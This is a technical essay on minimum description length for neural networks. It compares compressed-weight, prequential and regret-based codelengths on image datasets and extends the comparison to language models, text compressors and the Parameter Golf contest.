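The error in the formula is the training error, because Alice is sending the training labels. Papers on network compression usually report only the test error, so most of the calculations below use that instead. Networks tend to make fewer mistakes on their training images, so the calculated totals are more likely to be too long than too short. If a network made no training errors, the labels would take almost no bits and the total would be close to the codelength of the parameters.

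The formula also ignores everything except the network's first guess. This matters most for inaccurate networks, whose other probabilities contain a lot of information. At 66.5% accuracy, the formula gives 99 kbits for the CIFAR-10 labels, but the entire variational message, including the weights, takes 89 kbits. A lower training error may explain part of the difference.

Some papers count 1,000 bytes to a kilobyte and others 1,024. This can change a size by 2% to 5%, too little to move any of the networks below across the baseline.

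### MNIST

The totals in this table are calculations from published sizes and test errors. All lengths are in kbits.

| Method and network | Test error | Parameter cost | Data cost | Calculated total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Compression, LeNet-5 | 0.74% | 352 | 5 | 357 | 1.79 |
| Deep Compression, LeNet-300-100 | 1.58% | 216 | 10 | 226 | 1.13 |
| Soft weight-sharing, LeNet-300-100 | 1.94% | 133 | 12 | 145 | 0.73 |
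| Dynamic Network Surgery, LeNet-5 | 0.91% | 128 | 6 | 134 | 0.67 |
| Soft weight-sharing, LeNet-5 | 0.97% | 85 | 7 | 92 | 0.46 |
| MIRACLE, LeNet-5, lowest error | 0.69% | 24 | 5 | 29 | 0.15 |
| Bayesian Compression, LeNet-5 | 1.0% | 18 | 7 | 25 | 0.13 |
| MIRACLE, LeNet-5, smallest | 0.96% | 12 | 7 | 19 | 0.09 |

Deep Compression stays above the baseline, but Dynamic Network Surgery, a pruning method from 2016, was already below it. Its size in the table comes from Ullrich and colleagues' 2017 comparison with soft weight-sharing. Blier and Ollivier cite soft weight-sharing and Bayesian Compression as examples of network compression. They write that such codes are far longer than the uniform code for image classification, which was already wrong for MNIST at the time.

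Much the same steps as in Deep Compression were enough to beat the baseline on MNIST. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, used them to compress LeNet-5, but kept only 1.5% of the weights, compared with 8% in Deep Compression, and used 4 bits for each value. The compressed network takes 8.1 KiB, or 66 kbits, less than a fifth of Han and colleagues' LeNet-5. Zhou and colleagues don't report its error rate, but even if it got 5% of the labels wrong, the calculated total would be 93 kbits, less than half of the baseline.

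About 26 of the 66 kbits encode values, which leaves 40 kbits for positions and the codebook, or roughly 6.3 bits per remaining weight. Random positions would take 7.5 bits per weight, so the remaining weights seem to be clustered, as in LeNet-300-100.

MIRACLE's smallest network has the shortest total in the table, and its total is also shorter than the variational code's 22.2 or 24.1 kbits. Both methods describe the weights with independent bell curves. Blier and Ollivier were surprised by how long their variational codes were. They suggested that training might not find the best curves, that independent curves might fit the ideal distribution poorly, or that even the ideal Bayesian code might be long. They doubted that the prior was the cause, because priors of several widths gave similar results.

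MIRACLE's total shows that bell curves can do somewhat better on MNIST. Havasi and colleagues shared values between weights and trained a separate prior width for each layer. They also retrained between blocks, which makes later weights depend on earlier ones, so the final distribution is richer than a set of independent bell curves. They call this retraining crucial for good performance, which points towards Blier and Ollivier's second explanation. However, the networks also differ, and the total improves by only about 15% to 20%.

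Rounded random subspaces have even shorter codes for the weights. Lotfi and colleagues needed only 3.1 kbits for an MNIST network. They don't list its training error, but they guarantee at most 11.6% errors on new images. This guarantee depends mainly on the training error, the message length and the number of labels, so we can work backwards to a training error of about 4%. At that rate the labels take up to 22 kbits, for a total of up to 25 kbits. MIRACLE uses 9 more kbits for the weights and saves up to 15 on the labels. The comparison is close, though, because coding the labels with the subspace network's own probabilities might take far fewer than 22 kbits.

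### CIFAR-10

The uniform code for CIFAR-10 is slightly shorter than the one for MNIST, but accurate networks for CIFAR-10 take far more bits. The last two totals in the table are published figures that include the labels, and the others are calculations. All lengths are in kbits.

| Method and network | Test error | Parameter cost | Data cost | Total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-bit weights | 6.7% | 14,000 | 28 | 14,028 | 84 |
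| Bayesian Compression, VGG-16 | 9.2% | 4,200 | 37 | 4,237 | 26 |
| MIRACLE, VGG-16, lowest error | 6.57% | 3,072 | 28 | 3,100 | 19 |
| Soft weight-sharing, ResNet | 8.5% | 1,920 | 34 | 1,954 | 12 |
| MIRACLE, VGG-16, smallest | 10.0% | 1,080 | 39 | 1,119 | 6.7 |
| Variational | 33.5% or 38.4% | – | – | 89 | 0.54 |
| Rounded random subspace | not given | – | – | 70 | 0.42 |

For this dataset too, Blier and Ollivier's 2018 table could have listed a shorter code from a paper they cite. Ullrich and colleagues had compressed a ResNet with 2.7 million weights by a factor of 45, to about a seventh of the length in the table. That code would still have been twelve times as long as the uncompressed labels.

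Weights make up almost all of the total for the compressed networks. At a 10% error rate, the labels take 39 kbits, which leaves 127 kbits for the weights before the total reaches the baseline. The weights of the smallest VGG-16 take 8.5 times that much.

In the codes that beat the baseline, the labels seem to take up much more of the message. The CIFAR-10 network for which Lotfi and colleagues proved their best guarantee takes about 10 kbits to encode. Working backwards from the guarantee again yields a training error of about 32%, for which the formula gives up to 97 kbits for the labels. When Lotfi and colleagues varied the width of the same architecture, the shortest total, 70 kbits, came from a wider network than the best guarantee did. The code for the weights grew only slowly with width, so a wider network could shorten the total by predicting the labels better.

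So only the variational and random subspace codes have closed the gap on CIFAR-10. In the published results here, no network with about 90% accuracy comes close once Alice has to send its weights. This could mean that such a network needs more than 127 kbits of information, or that the codes used for its weights waste most of their bits. Prequential coding helps decide between these explanations because it can use the same kind of accurate network without sending the weights.

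### ImageNet

ImageNet has a much longer uniform code, at 12.8 Mbits, but the networks compressed with Deep Compression are longer still, at 55 Mbits for AlexNet and 90 Mbits for VGG-16. The result is different for smaller architectures. The totals below are calculations, given in Mbits.

| Network and method | Error rate used | Parameter cost | Data cost | Calculated total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
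| VGG-16, Deep Compression | 31.17% (test) | 90.4 | 5.1 | 95.5 | 7.5 |
| AlexNet, Deep Compression | 42.78% (test) | 55.2 | 6.7 | 61.9 | 4.8 |
| SqueezeNet, compressed | 42.8% (AlexNet's) | 3.9 | 6.7 | 10.7 | 0.84 |
| MobileNet 0.5, pruned and rounded | 35% (training) | 3.7 | 5.7 | 9.4 | 0.73 |

SqueezeNet's designers compressed it to 0.47 MiB in 2016. Zhou and colleagues describe it as more accurate than AlexNet, so AlexNet's error rate should give a cautious estimate of the bits needed to encode the labels using the network. For SqueezeNet, ordinary network compression gives a much shorter code than the unrounded subspace method, which takes over 16 Mbits for the weights alone.

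MobileNet is a family of small networks designed for phones. Zhou and colleagues removed 67% of the parameters in one version, MobileNet 0.5, and rounded the rest with a codebook, which reduced the network to 452 KiB. This size excludes the biases and some normalisation settings, which they call a negligible fraction of the parameters. The total codelength is 3.4 Mbits below the baseline, so it would still be below the baseline if these were included.

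They also report the training accuracy, so the calculation for MobileNet doesn't have to substitute validation accuracy. The network classified 65% of the training images correctly, while the pruned version, before rounding, got 60% on the validation images. Using the validation figure would have raised the codelength of the labels from 5.7 to 6.4 Mbits and the total by about 7%.

We can shorten the code for the labels by using more of MobileNet's predictions. The correct class was among MobileNet's top five for 87% of the training images, and for 22% it was one of the five but not the first. Alice can tell Bob whether the correct class is the first prediction, one of the next four or none of the five, and then identify the class within that group. This takes 3.8 Mbits for all the labels and reduces the calculated total to 7.5 Mbits, a ratio of 0.59.

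The weights could take fewer bits too. Zhou and colleagues found that the network tolerates some random noise in its weights, and calculated an effective size of 350 KiB from this. This is a bits-back saving, so Alice could approach it by sending a random sample of good weights, as in MIRACLE. The total would then be about 6.7 Mbits, or 0.53 times the uniform code. The accuracy figures already account for the noise.

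Lotfi and colleagues used a rounded random subspace to encode the weights of MobileViT, another small network, in 46.3 kilobytes, or 0.38 Mbits. They guarantee an error rate of at most 93.5% on new images, from which we can calculate a training error of about 73%. At that rate the labels take up to 10.4 Mbits, for a total of up to 10.8 Mbits. MobileNet's weights take almost ten times as many bits, but its calculated total is shorter because it predicts the labels much better.

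### How many bits the labels allow

The length of the uniform code, n log₂ K, limits how many bits Alice can use for the weights. ImageNet has 26 times as many training labels as CIFAR-10, and each takes three times as many bits because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has 10, so its uniform code is 77 times as long. That length is about 10 bits per weight for SqueezeNet, which has about 1.25 million weights, compared with 0.21 for AlexNet.

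This explains why pruning and rounding are enough for a small ImageNet network. If Alice rounded every weight in SqueezeNet to 4 bits, with no pruning or entropy coding, the weights would take 5 Mbits. Adding 6.7 Mbits for the labels would bring the total to 11.7 Mbits, which is below the baseline, provided the rounding did not make the network's predictions worse.

MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ because handwritten digits are easier to classify. The baseline doesn't explain the difference, since the uniform codes for the two datasets have nearly the same length. MIRACLE can describe a network with 99% accuracy on MNIST in 12 kbits, but it takes about 90 times as many bits to describe one with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

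We can also ask how many labels Alice would need to send before a given network pays for itself. Each label saves log₂ K − H(e) − e log₂(K − 1) bits compared with the uniform code, and dividing the parameter cost by this saving gives the break-even number. If the labels belong to new images of the same kind, the test error is the right one to use. These numbers are calculations as well:

| Network and method | Saving per label | Labels needed | Training labels in the dataset |
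|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MIRACLE, smallest | 3.21 bits | 3,800 | 60,000 |
| LeNet-300-100, Deep Compression | 3.15 bits | 68,000 | 60,000 |
| VGG-16 for CIFAR-10, MIRACLE, smallest | 2.54 bits | 430,000 | 50,000 |
| One-bit weights for CIFAR-10 | 2.75 bits | 5.1 million | 50,000 |
| MobileNet 0.5, pruned and rounded | 5.01 bits | 740,000 | 1.28 million |
| SqueezeNet, compressed | 4.72 bits | 840,000 | 1.28 million |
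| AlexNet, Deep Compression | 4.72 bits | 11.7 million | 1.28 million |

A ratio above 1 may therefore depend as much on the size of the dataset as on the network or the code. The VGG-16 file is 6.7 times too long for CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels, but sending it would save bits if Alice had 500,000 labels.

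## Prequential coding: the same networks with no weights sent

Alice can send Bob a few labels, let him train a network on them, and use that network to shorten the next part of the message. Bob ends up with the trained network even though Alice sends only labels. This is the prequential code, short for "predictive sequential", which grew out of work by the statistician Philip Dawid in 1984.

### How the code works

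For CIFAR-10, Blier and Ollivier used these steps:

1. Alice sends the first 10 labels with the uniform code, which takes 33 bits.
2. Alice and Bob each train a network on those 10 examples, with the same starting weights and the same seed for every random choice.
3. Alice encodes the next 10 labels with this network, and Bob decodes them with his copy.
4. Both retrain on all 20 examples and use the new network for the next 20 labels.
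5. They keep doubling the number of examples until a network trained on 40,960 of them encodes the last 9,040 labels.

If they train after t₁, t₂, … labels, the message has the length

L(prequential) = t₁ log₂ K − Σₛ Σᵢ log₂ p_θₛ(yᵢ|xᵢ),

where θₛ are the weights trained on the first tₛ labels, and i runs from tₛ + 1 to tₛ₊₁. There is no term for the parameters. After the last block Bob has every label, so he can train the final network himself, as Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, point out, and this takes no further bits.

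Memorising labels doesn't shorten this code, because each network encodes labels it hasn't trained on yet. The message is short only if the networks predict new labels well at every stage.

Retraining after every label would take 50,000 training runs. With doubling blocks, the networks train on 81,910 examples in total. At the same number of passes, this is about 1.6 times the work of one run on the full dataset, plus the final run.

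Alice and Bob have to agree on more for prequential coding than for a two-part code. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) lists the architecture, the starting weights, the optimiser and its settings, and any changes made to the training images. The length of the source code, including its libraries, gives an upper bound on the bits needed to specify all of this. The paper recommends counting these bits when comparing very different methods.

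### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The table compares Blier and Ollivier's results with the shortest totals from the previous section. Lengths are in kbits.

| Code | MNIST | Ratio | CIFAR-10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 | 1 | 166 | 1 |
| Shortest total with weights sent | 19 | 0.09 | 70 | 0.42 |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 0.02 | 45.3 | 0.27 |
| Prequential, switching between models | 4.05 | 0.02 | 34.6 | 0.21 |
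| Prequential, switching between stopping times | 4.05 | 0.02 | 34.9 | 0.21 |

The MNIST network has eight convolutional layers and is 99.5% accurate on the test set. The CIFAR-10 network, a version of VGG with 13 convolutional layers, is 93.3% accurate. On CIFAR-10, the codes that included the weights beat the baseline only with much less accurate networks.

The MNIST message is about 510 bytes long, which is shorter than most training scripts, so the ratio of 0.02 depends on not counting the shared program.

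The code length depends on the training method as well as the architecture. Blier and Ollivier trained the same VGG network twice, once plainly and once with data augmentation and batch normalisation. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as mirror images, and batch normalisation rescales the signals inside the network to make training steadier. The 45.3 kbits come from the second version, and the plain one took more bits. Since they added both techniques at once, we can't tell how much each contributed.

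Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, obtained much shorter codes on several image datasets. They train the network continuously, mixing each new batch of examples with older ones. Before training on a new batch, they use its labels to adjust a single number that controls how confident the predictions are. This helps because an overconfident network needs many bits to encode the labels it predicts wrongly.

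They also showed that the codelength depends on how quickly a network learns. They overlaid three MNIST digits in red, green and blue, and used the red digit as the label. After training on 100,000 examples, networks that saw all three colours did about as well on new images as networks that saw only red. But the extra colours lengthened the prequential code by about 300 nats, or 430 bits. Most of the increase came from the first 2,000 examples, while the networks were still learning to ignore green and blue.

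### The slow start

A large network trained on a few dozen images can be confidently wrong, which makes its code longer than the uniform code. On CIFAR-10, the better VGG network began to save bits on new labels after about 1,000 examples, but it had already wasted so many that its total code length didn't fall below the uniform code's until about 5,000. Tim van Erven, Peter Grünwald and Steven de Rooij called this the catch-up phenomenon in 2012.

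To remedy this, Alice picks whichever model gives the shortest code for each block and tells Bob which one. Blier and Ollivier let her choose among the uniform code, a small convolutional network and the two versions of VGG. Naming one of four models takes 2 bits per block, or 26 bits for the 13 blocks after the first, and switching models saved 10.7 kbits.

She can get nearly the same saving with a single architecture by choosing how long to train it. After only a few passes through a small dataset, a network still predicts less extreme probabilities, so its errors add fewer bits to the code. With a choice of up to 10 passes, this code was only 300 bits longer than the one that switched between models.

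On MNIST, switching saved just 50 bits.

### Does the gap come from the code or the network?

The previous section left open whether an accurate CIFAR-10 network needs more than 127 kbits of information, or whether the codes for its weights waste most of their bits. The prequential result supports the second explanation, by the following argument:

1. After receiving 45.3 kbits, Bob has all the labels and can train a network with about 93% accuracy.
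2. Those 45.3 kbits are therefore enough to describe the network's weights to someone who has the images and the training program.
3. MIRACLE used 3,072 kbits for the weights of a network with about the same accuracy, and the network with one-bit weights took 14,000.
4. So nearly all of those bits come from the way the weights were encoded, and not from what the network had to learn.

The argument holds even though the networks differ, as long as Bob can reproduce the training. Blier and Ollivier trained their own VGG and never tried to compress its weights, and on MNIST even the accuracies differ. But once Bob has the labels, he can train any network. Given the recipe and seed for MIRACLE's network, he could repeat its training and compression exactly. If that recipe took 10 kilobytes, the total would be about 125 kbits, still far below 3,072 kbits.

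Prequential coding requires Bob to have the training images and time to train. The raw CIFAR-10 training images take 1.2 Gbits, which the codelength leaves out. A phone that receives MIRACLE's 384-kilobyte file can classify pictures immediately, without any training images. For a receiver like that, the prequential result doesn't show that a much shorter file exists. Some of the extra bits in a compressed network may be needed to make it usable straight away.

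The argument also gives little information about any particular network. Bob recovers the weights by training on the labels in the message, so the same 45.3 kbits would be enough for a tiny, huge or badly overfitted network, as long as he had its recipe. Even under the uniform code, no network trained on these labels needs more than 166 kbits plus a recipe. The prequential code's contribution is to encode the labels and an accurate network together in far fewer bits than the uniform code needs for the labels.

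That is enough to show that an accurate network can save more bits on the CIFAR-10 labels than its complexity adds. To find how many of the 45.3 kbits belong to the network, we have to separate them from the bits that only identify the labels.

### Subtracting the final loss

Blier and Ollivier suggested taking the prequential code length and subtracting the number of bits the labels would take if Bob already had the final network. On a graph of the loss during training, the remainder is the area between the curve and its final level. A network that learns quickly has a small area, so it counts as simple.

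The subtraction estimates a code length but doesn't provide a code of that length. Alice can't delete the "label bits" from her message and send the rest, because Bob needs the labels to train. Finzi and colleagues justify the estimate with a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, by which the complexity of the weights is roughly the joint complexity of the weights and data minus the complexity of the data given the weights. However, the measured lengths are only upper bounds on those two quantities, and subtracting one upper bound from another needn't give an upper bound on their difference. Even if a program of the estimated length exists, running it may take far longer than training.

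The estimate can still be useful. Marty and colleagues trained small networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5, on images where the digit's colour or a hidden watermark also gave clues. They used the area under the loss curve as the code length of the parameters needed to rely on each clue, and added the code length of the labels given that clue. From these totals they predicted how many training examples networks would need before switching from one clue to another. The predicted and observed numbers had a correlation of 0.976. They kept the task simple because measuring prequential codelengths takes many training runs.

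### Regret and the description length of the weights

Yang and colleagues gave the subtraction a firmer basis. They define the regret as

R = L(prequential) + Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ),

where θ are the final weights and the sum covers all the training labels. The second term is negative, so this is the prequential codelength minus the final training loss in bits.

Their theorem compares the regret with an idealised code for the weights. Suppose we keep the images fixed, draw new labels many times from their true probabilities, and train a network on each set. Let T(θ) be the probability of ending up with the weights θ. A code based on T would send them in −log₂ T(θ) bits. If training has no randomness of its own, then on average

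R ≥ −log₂ T(θ) + KL(P‖Q),

where P is the true distribution of the labels and Q is the one behind the prequential code. The KL divergence is never negative, so the average regret is at least the average description length of the weights. When training is random, the bits-back argument applies, and the description length is reduced by the random bits that Bob can recover.

The theorem assumes that

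p_θ(labels) ≥ T(labels|θ).

The left side is the probability the trained network gives to all its training labels. The right side is the probability that these labels, rather than some other set, led to the weights θ. Yang and colleagues expect this to hold when the network fits its labels almost perfectly and many other sets of labels would have produced the same weights. It fails if the network fits badly or if the weights nearly determine the labels. They can't check it directly for a deep network.

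The assumption is doubtful for ordinary networks, since changing even one label will usually change some of the millions of weights slightly. But much of the result holds without it. If training is deterministic and the images are fixed, the labels determine the weights, so the weights can't contain more information than the labels. On average, no code can send the labels in fewer bits than their entropy, so the full prequential codelength is at least the description length under T. The assumption is needed only to subtract the final training loss, which is close to zero for a network that fits its labels almost perfectly.

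A bigger limitation is that Bob could use the code based on T only if he knew the true probabilities of the labels, which the network is supposed to learn. If every image had only one possible label, training would always give the same weights, and the code would describe them in zero bits no matter how much the network had learned. So the theorem connects the regret to the length of a code that Alice couldn't use to send the weights.

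### Regret and errors on new images

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the regret correlates with the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's performance on training and test data. They trained 540 networks on samples of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, varying the depth and the training settings, and kept those with a training accuracy above 85%. The correlation was 0.92, whether they measured the gap in loss or in errors. The best of the earlier measures they tested reached 0.84 for loss and 0.72 for errors.

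Some of this correlation comes from how the two quantities are defined. The regret per label is the average loss on labels the network hasn't trained on yet, minus the final training loss, and the generalisation gap in loss is the test loss minus the same training loss. In these experiments, networks that had already trained on at least 40% of the data encoded about half of the labels, and their loss on new labels was probably close to the final test loss. The regret is still useful because it can be computed without a separate test set, but the correlation is weak evidence that description length explains generalisation.

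On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the correlation was also strong across 99 networks. Three of them had negative regret, which can't be an upper bound on any description length. These three had fitted fewer than a quarter of their training labels, so the theorem didn't apply to them.

### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues (January 2026) subtract the test loss instead:

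EDL = L(prequential) − n × (average test loss in bits).

Excess description length (EDL) counts only the information that helps the network predict new examples. It was developed to study whether further training teaches a language model something new or brings out an ability it already had. An earlier measure, surplus description length, subtracts the best loss any network of that kind could reach, which is usually unknown. EDL is never larger than surplus description length, and it can be calculated from a training log and a test set.

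The two subtractions can give very different results. In the table, the test loss for the true labels is an estimate based on the VGG network's 6.7% error rate, and both rows assume that the final network fits its training labels perfectly.

| CIFAR-10 labels | Prequential | Regret | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 45 kbits | 45 kbits | about 17 kbits |
| Random | about 166 kbits | about 166 kbits | about 0 |

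The regret includes the 166 kbits that a network stores when it memorises random labels. Those bits are useless for new images, so the EDL leaves them out.

With random labels, the EDL is zero if the network's loss on test images stays at the uniform code's 3.3 bits per label. A network that has memorised random labels may instead make confident guesses, which raises the test loss and can make the EDL negative. Donoway and colleagues prove that the EDL is non-negative on average if no training step is expected to increase the loss on new data. Training for too long can break this condition.

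### Why noisy data make the code long

Image labels suit the prequential code because there is so little noise in them. On MNIST the whole message takes 0.07 bits per label, so the unpredictable part must be smaller still. Most data are less tidy. Qiu and colleagues split the expected codelength into

Σ H(data) + Σ KL(true distribution‖current network),

with one term of each kind for every training step. H is the entropy of the data, which even a perfect model would have to pay for.

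In one experiment, Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of their yes-or-no labels at random. Coding the labels with a network that relies only on the digit's shape therefore takes at least 0.61 bits per label on average, or 61 kbits for 100,000 labels. Another 100,000 labels would add another 61 kbits even if the network had nothing left to learn about the shapes, so the message would become a longer description of the same network.

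For text and images, the data's entropy can take up most of the message. For Qiu and colleagues' models with 100 million parameters, the prequential codes were longer than the 3.2 Gbits needed to store the weights at 32 bits each. Requential coding avoids sending the entropy by letting Bob train on random samples instead of the actual data.

Subtracting the final loss removes most of the entropy too, but the estimate is still too high. Finzi and colleagues found that it was typically several times the requential codelength. At every step, the prequential code includes bits for the whole difference between the network and the true distribution, although the network learns only a little of that difference from each batch.

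## Language models: more data than parameters

Language models have fewer weights than there are bits in their training labels, unlike image classifiers, which have far more. A language model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it, so every token in the training text serves as a label, and developers often use 20 or more tokens per parameter. Alice now sends Bob the text itself, none of which he has at the start.

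GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the uniform code takes 15.6 bits per token. With 20 tokens of data per parameter, that is 312 bits per parameter. A weight stored in 16 bits takes only 5% of that, or 0.8 bits per token. If the model saves more than this on each token, Alice beats the uniform code without compressing the weights.

Real models save much more. Lifar and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-1B needed 3.29 bits per token on a standard text. The table gives the total length of both parts of the message at 20 tokens per parameter, using their results for rounded weights. Llama's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so a uniform code takes about 17 bits per token, or 339 bits per parameter.

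| Bits per weight | Data cost per parameter | Total per parameter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65.7 bits | 81.7 bits | 0.24 |
| 4 | 66.2 bits | 70.2 bits | 0.21 |
| 3 | 68.0 bits | 71.0 bits | 0.21 |
| 2 | 80.3 bits | 82.3 bits | 0.24 |
| 1 | 127.3 bits | 128.3 bits | 0.38 |

Rounding the weights from 16 bits to 4 shortens the message by 14%. Rounding from 4 bits to 1 saves another 3 bits per weight but adds 61 bits to the text. Even if rounding to 1 bit didn't worsen the model's predictions, it would shorten the 16-bit message by only 18%. These numbers are rough because they assume 20 tokens per parameter, and Llama trained on far more. A model with less training would predict the text less well, and rounding would probably harm it less.

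With more training text, the weights make up less of the message. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, or 1,875 tokens per parameter. At Llama-3.2-1B's loss, encoding that text would take about 6,200 bits per parameter, so 16-bit weights would be 0.3% of the message. If rounding to 4 bits raised the loss as much as it did in the smaller model, 16-bit weights would take 12 more bits each but save about 44 bits of text per weight. Alice's message might then be shorter with 16-bit weights than with 4-bit ones, although some precision in between would be better still.

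### Ordinary compressors as the baseline

A ratio of 0.24 is less impressive for text than for image labels, because the uniform code gives the word "the" as long a codeword as a rare surname and makes no use of grammar, spelling or repetition. Any file compression program uses some of these patterns. If a token covers about four bytes of English, the uniform code takes about 3.9 bits per byte, and gzip, a program from the early 1990s, takes a third less.

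Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs by how well they compress the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. Each total is the size of the compressed file plus the size of the program that Bob needs to decode it.

| Program | Total size | Bits per byte | Decoding time |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 323 MB | 2.58 | 17 seconds |
| bzip2 | 254 MB | 2.03 | 2 minutes |
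| zstd | 216 MB | 1.73 | 2 seconds |
| xz | 197 MB | 1.58 | 20 seconds |
| cmix | 108 MB | 0.87 | 7 days |
| nncp | 107 MB | 0.86 | 3 days |

The top-ranked program, nncp, is a prequential code. It starts with a transformer with pseudorandom weights and trains it on the text during encoding. Bob's copy repeats the training during decoding, which is why he needs three days. The message contains 106.6 MB of encoded text and 0.6 MB of software, with no trained weights. The next-ranked program, cmix, combines the predictions of many small models that also learn during coding. Such programs can also include a few trained weights. *cmix-obias*, a submission to the Hutter Prize for compressing the same file, includes 23,002 bytes of them.

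### A large model for a small file

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used trained language models to compress the same Wikipedia file. They trained three small transformers on the file's first tenth and also used three larger existing models. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, first excluding the weights, then counting them at 16 bits each.

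| Model | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 200,000 weights | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| Transformer, 800,000 weights | 21.7% | 21.9% |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion weights | 11.3% | 211.3% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9% | 1,408.9% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |

The largest model encodes the text in 83 MB, but its weights take up 140 GB, which is 140 times the size of the original file. Rounding them to 4 bits would still leave 35 GB. Of these models, the transformer with 3.2 million weights has the smallest total size when the weights are included. Its total of 177 MB is smaller than xz's and 65% larger than nncp's.

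The comparison is a little unfair to the language models, because Delétang and colleagues cut the file into 2,048-byte pieces and encoded each one independently. The same restriction increased gzip's output from 32.3% to 48.1% of the file's original size.

Chinchilla's 140 GB of parameters would be worth sending with a long enough text. Compared with xz, Chinchilla saves about 114 MB per gigabyte, so Alice would make up for the 140 GB after about 1.2 terabytes of similar text. Compared with nncp, it saves only 24 MB per gigabyte, so she would need almost 6 terabytes, or more if nncp's compression kept improving as it processed more text.

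If Bob already has the model, its weights add nothing to the message length, as with the base models in the section on random subspaces. Not counting its weights, Chinchilla compressed greyscale image patches to 43.4% of their size and speech to 16.4%, although it was trained mainly on text. The image format PNG reached 58.5% and the audio format FLAC 30.3%.

If a model's weights aren't counted, it must not have seen the file, and most language models have trained on Wikipedia. Nacrith, a compressor by Tacconelli (2026), uses a small language model with about 500 MB of weights. It shrinks the first 100 MB of the Wikipedia file to 11.7 MB, while cmix needs 14.6 MB. To check that the model wasn't just remembering the text, Tacconelli also compressed a document published after its training data ended. That took 0.72 bits per byte, fewer than the 0.94 for Wikipedia. So the model's advantage doesn't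 depend on having seen the text, but Alice would still have to compress a lot of text before the savings exceeded the 500 MB of weights.

### Parameter Golf

From March 18 to April 30, 2026, OpenAI ran a contest called Parameter Golf that capped the size of the first part of the message. The training code and compressed weights together had to fit in 16,000,000 bytes, and training could take at most ten minutes on eight H100s, a type of data-centre chip. The score was the number of bits per byte the model needed to encode text it hadn't trained on. Mintlify's *data pipeline* page identifies this text as the first 50,000 documents of a fixed, shuffled sample of FineWeb, a collection of English web pages. Entrants had to round and compress the model before scoring it, so any damage from rounding affected the score.

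The starting model OpenAI supplied, described in Mintlify's *What is Parameter Golf?*, was a 15.9 MB transformer with nine layers and a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens. It scored 1.2244. More than 1,000 people took part, most of them using AI coding agents, according to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*. The best verified score by the deadline was 1.058. *learn parameter golf*, a guide to the entries, lists a record of 1.0576 with a 15.98 MB file. OpenAI accepted an entry with about that score that arrived on May 1, after the deadline.

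### Fitting more weights into 16 MB

The starting model stored its weights in 8 bits. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf*, report that switching to 6 bits freed about 4 MB, which entrants used to widen the layers and add two more. The entrants trained with straight-through gradients so the network could adapt to the coarser grid. Early entries kept the embeddings, the table of numbers that represents the tokens, at 16 bits. The starting model also used this table to produce its predictions, so rounding errors there affected the output directly.

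Many entrants then rounded the trained weights with GPTQ, which needs sample text to measure each layer's inputs. One entrant had the trained model write that text. In an entry from April, rounding and compression worsened the score slightly, from 1.090 to 1.102, while reducing the weights to less than half the space they would have taken at 16 bits.

Formats with one bit or three values per weight scored worse on average than 6-bit formats. The time limit may partly explain this, since a larger model needs longer training. One entrant fitted 106 million one-bit weights into 15.7 MB and reached 1.124, but only after more than two hours of training.

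Lossless compression saved a little more space. Many entrants replaced general-purpose programs such as zlib and zstd with Brotli, which compressed the weights better. *Custom Serialization for Parameter-Golf* describes a format designed for the weights. A 6-bit weight has only 64 possible values, so an entropy coder can work directly from the frequency of each value. Rows of weights with similar frequencies share a table, and the format stores numbers of different precision separately. This shrank a file from 15.51 to 15.15 MB without changing the model. At 6 bits each, another 480,000 weights would fit in the saved space.

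Entrants also reused weights through depth recurrence, which passes the signal through some layers several times. This makes the network deeper without adding bytes, but also slower and harder to train. The first accepted entry to use it successfully repeated layers 4 and 5, began the repetition only halfway through training, and gave the repeated layers some separate weights.

### Training on the text while decoding it

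Some of the shortest codes came from updating the model's weights during the test. In the version OpenAI describes, the model encodes a block of a document, trains on that block, and uses the updated weights to encode the next one. It returns to its original weights at the start of each document. The updates are low-rank, as in LoRA, which makes them fast.

For Alice, this combines a two-part code with a prequential one:

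L = L(θ₀) − Σₛ log₂ p_θₛ(block s | earlier text).

Alice sends the weights θ₀ once. Bob decodes the first block with them and then trains on it exactly as she did, so both have the weights θ₁ for the second block. The updates take no bits, because Bob already has the text they come from.

Alice must encode each block before training on it. Otherwise, Bob would need the block in order to decode it, and the score would no longer be a codelength. Paudel and Sheshappanavar describe some methods, including the one behind the best scores, as adapting to the entire test text before scoring it. If this is literally true, those scores are not codelengths, so the totals below are based on the assumption that the accepted entries encoded each block first.

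Bob can also use the decoded text in simpler ways. The starting model's test split the text into blocks of 1,024 tokens and encoded each one separately, so tokens near the beginning of a block had little context. A sliding window gives every token at least 960 earlier tokens of context. This lowered the score by 0.032 with the same weights but needed 16 times as many passes through the network.

Other entrants mixed the network's predictions with those of an n-gram model, which counts what followed the last few bytes or tokens earlier in the text:

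P = λ P_network + (1 − λ) P_n-gram.

If the counts start at zero and include only text Bob has already decoded, they take no space in the file. Compression programs have used such counts since the 1980s.

### What helped

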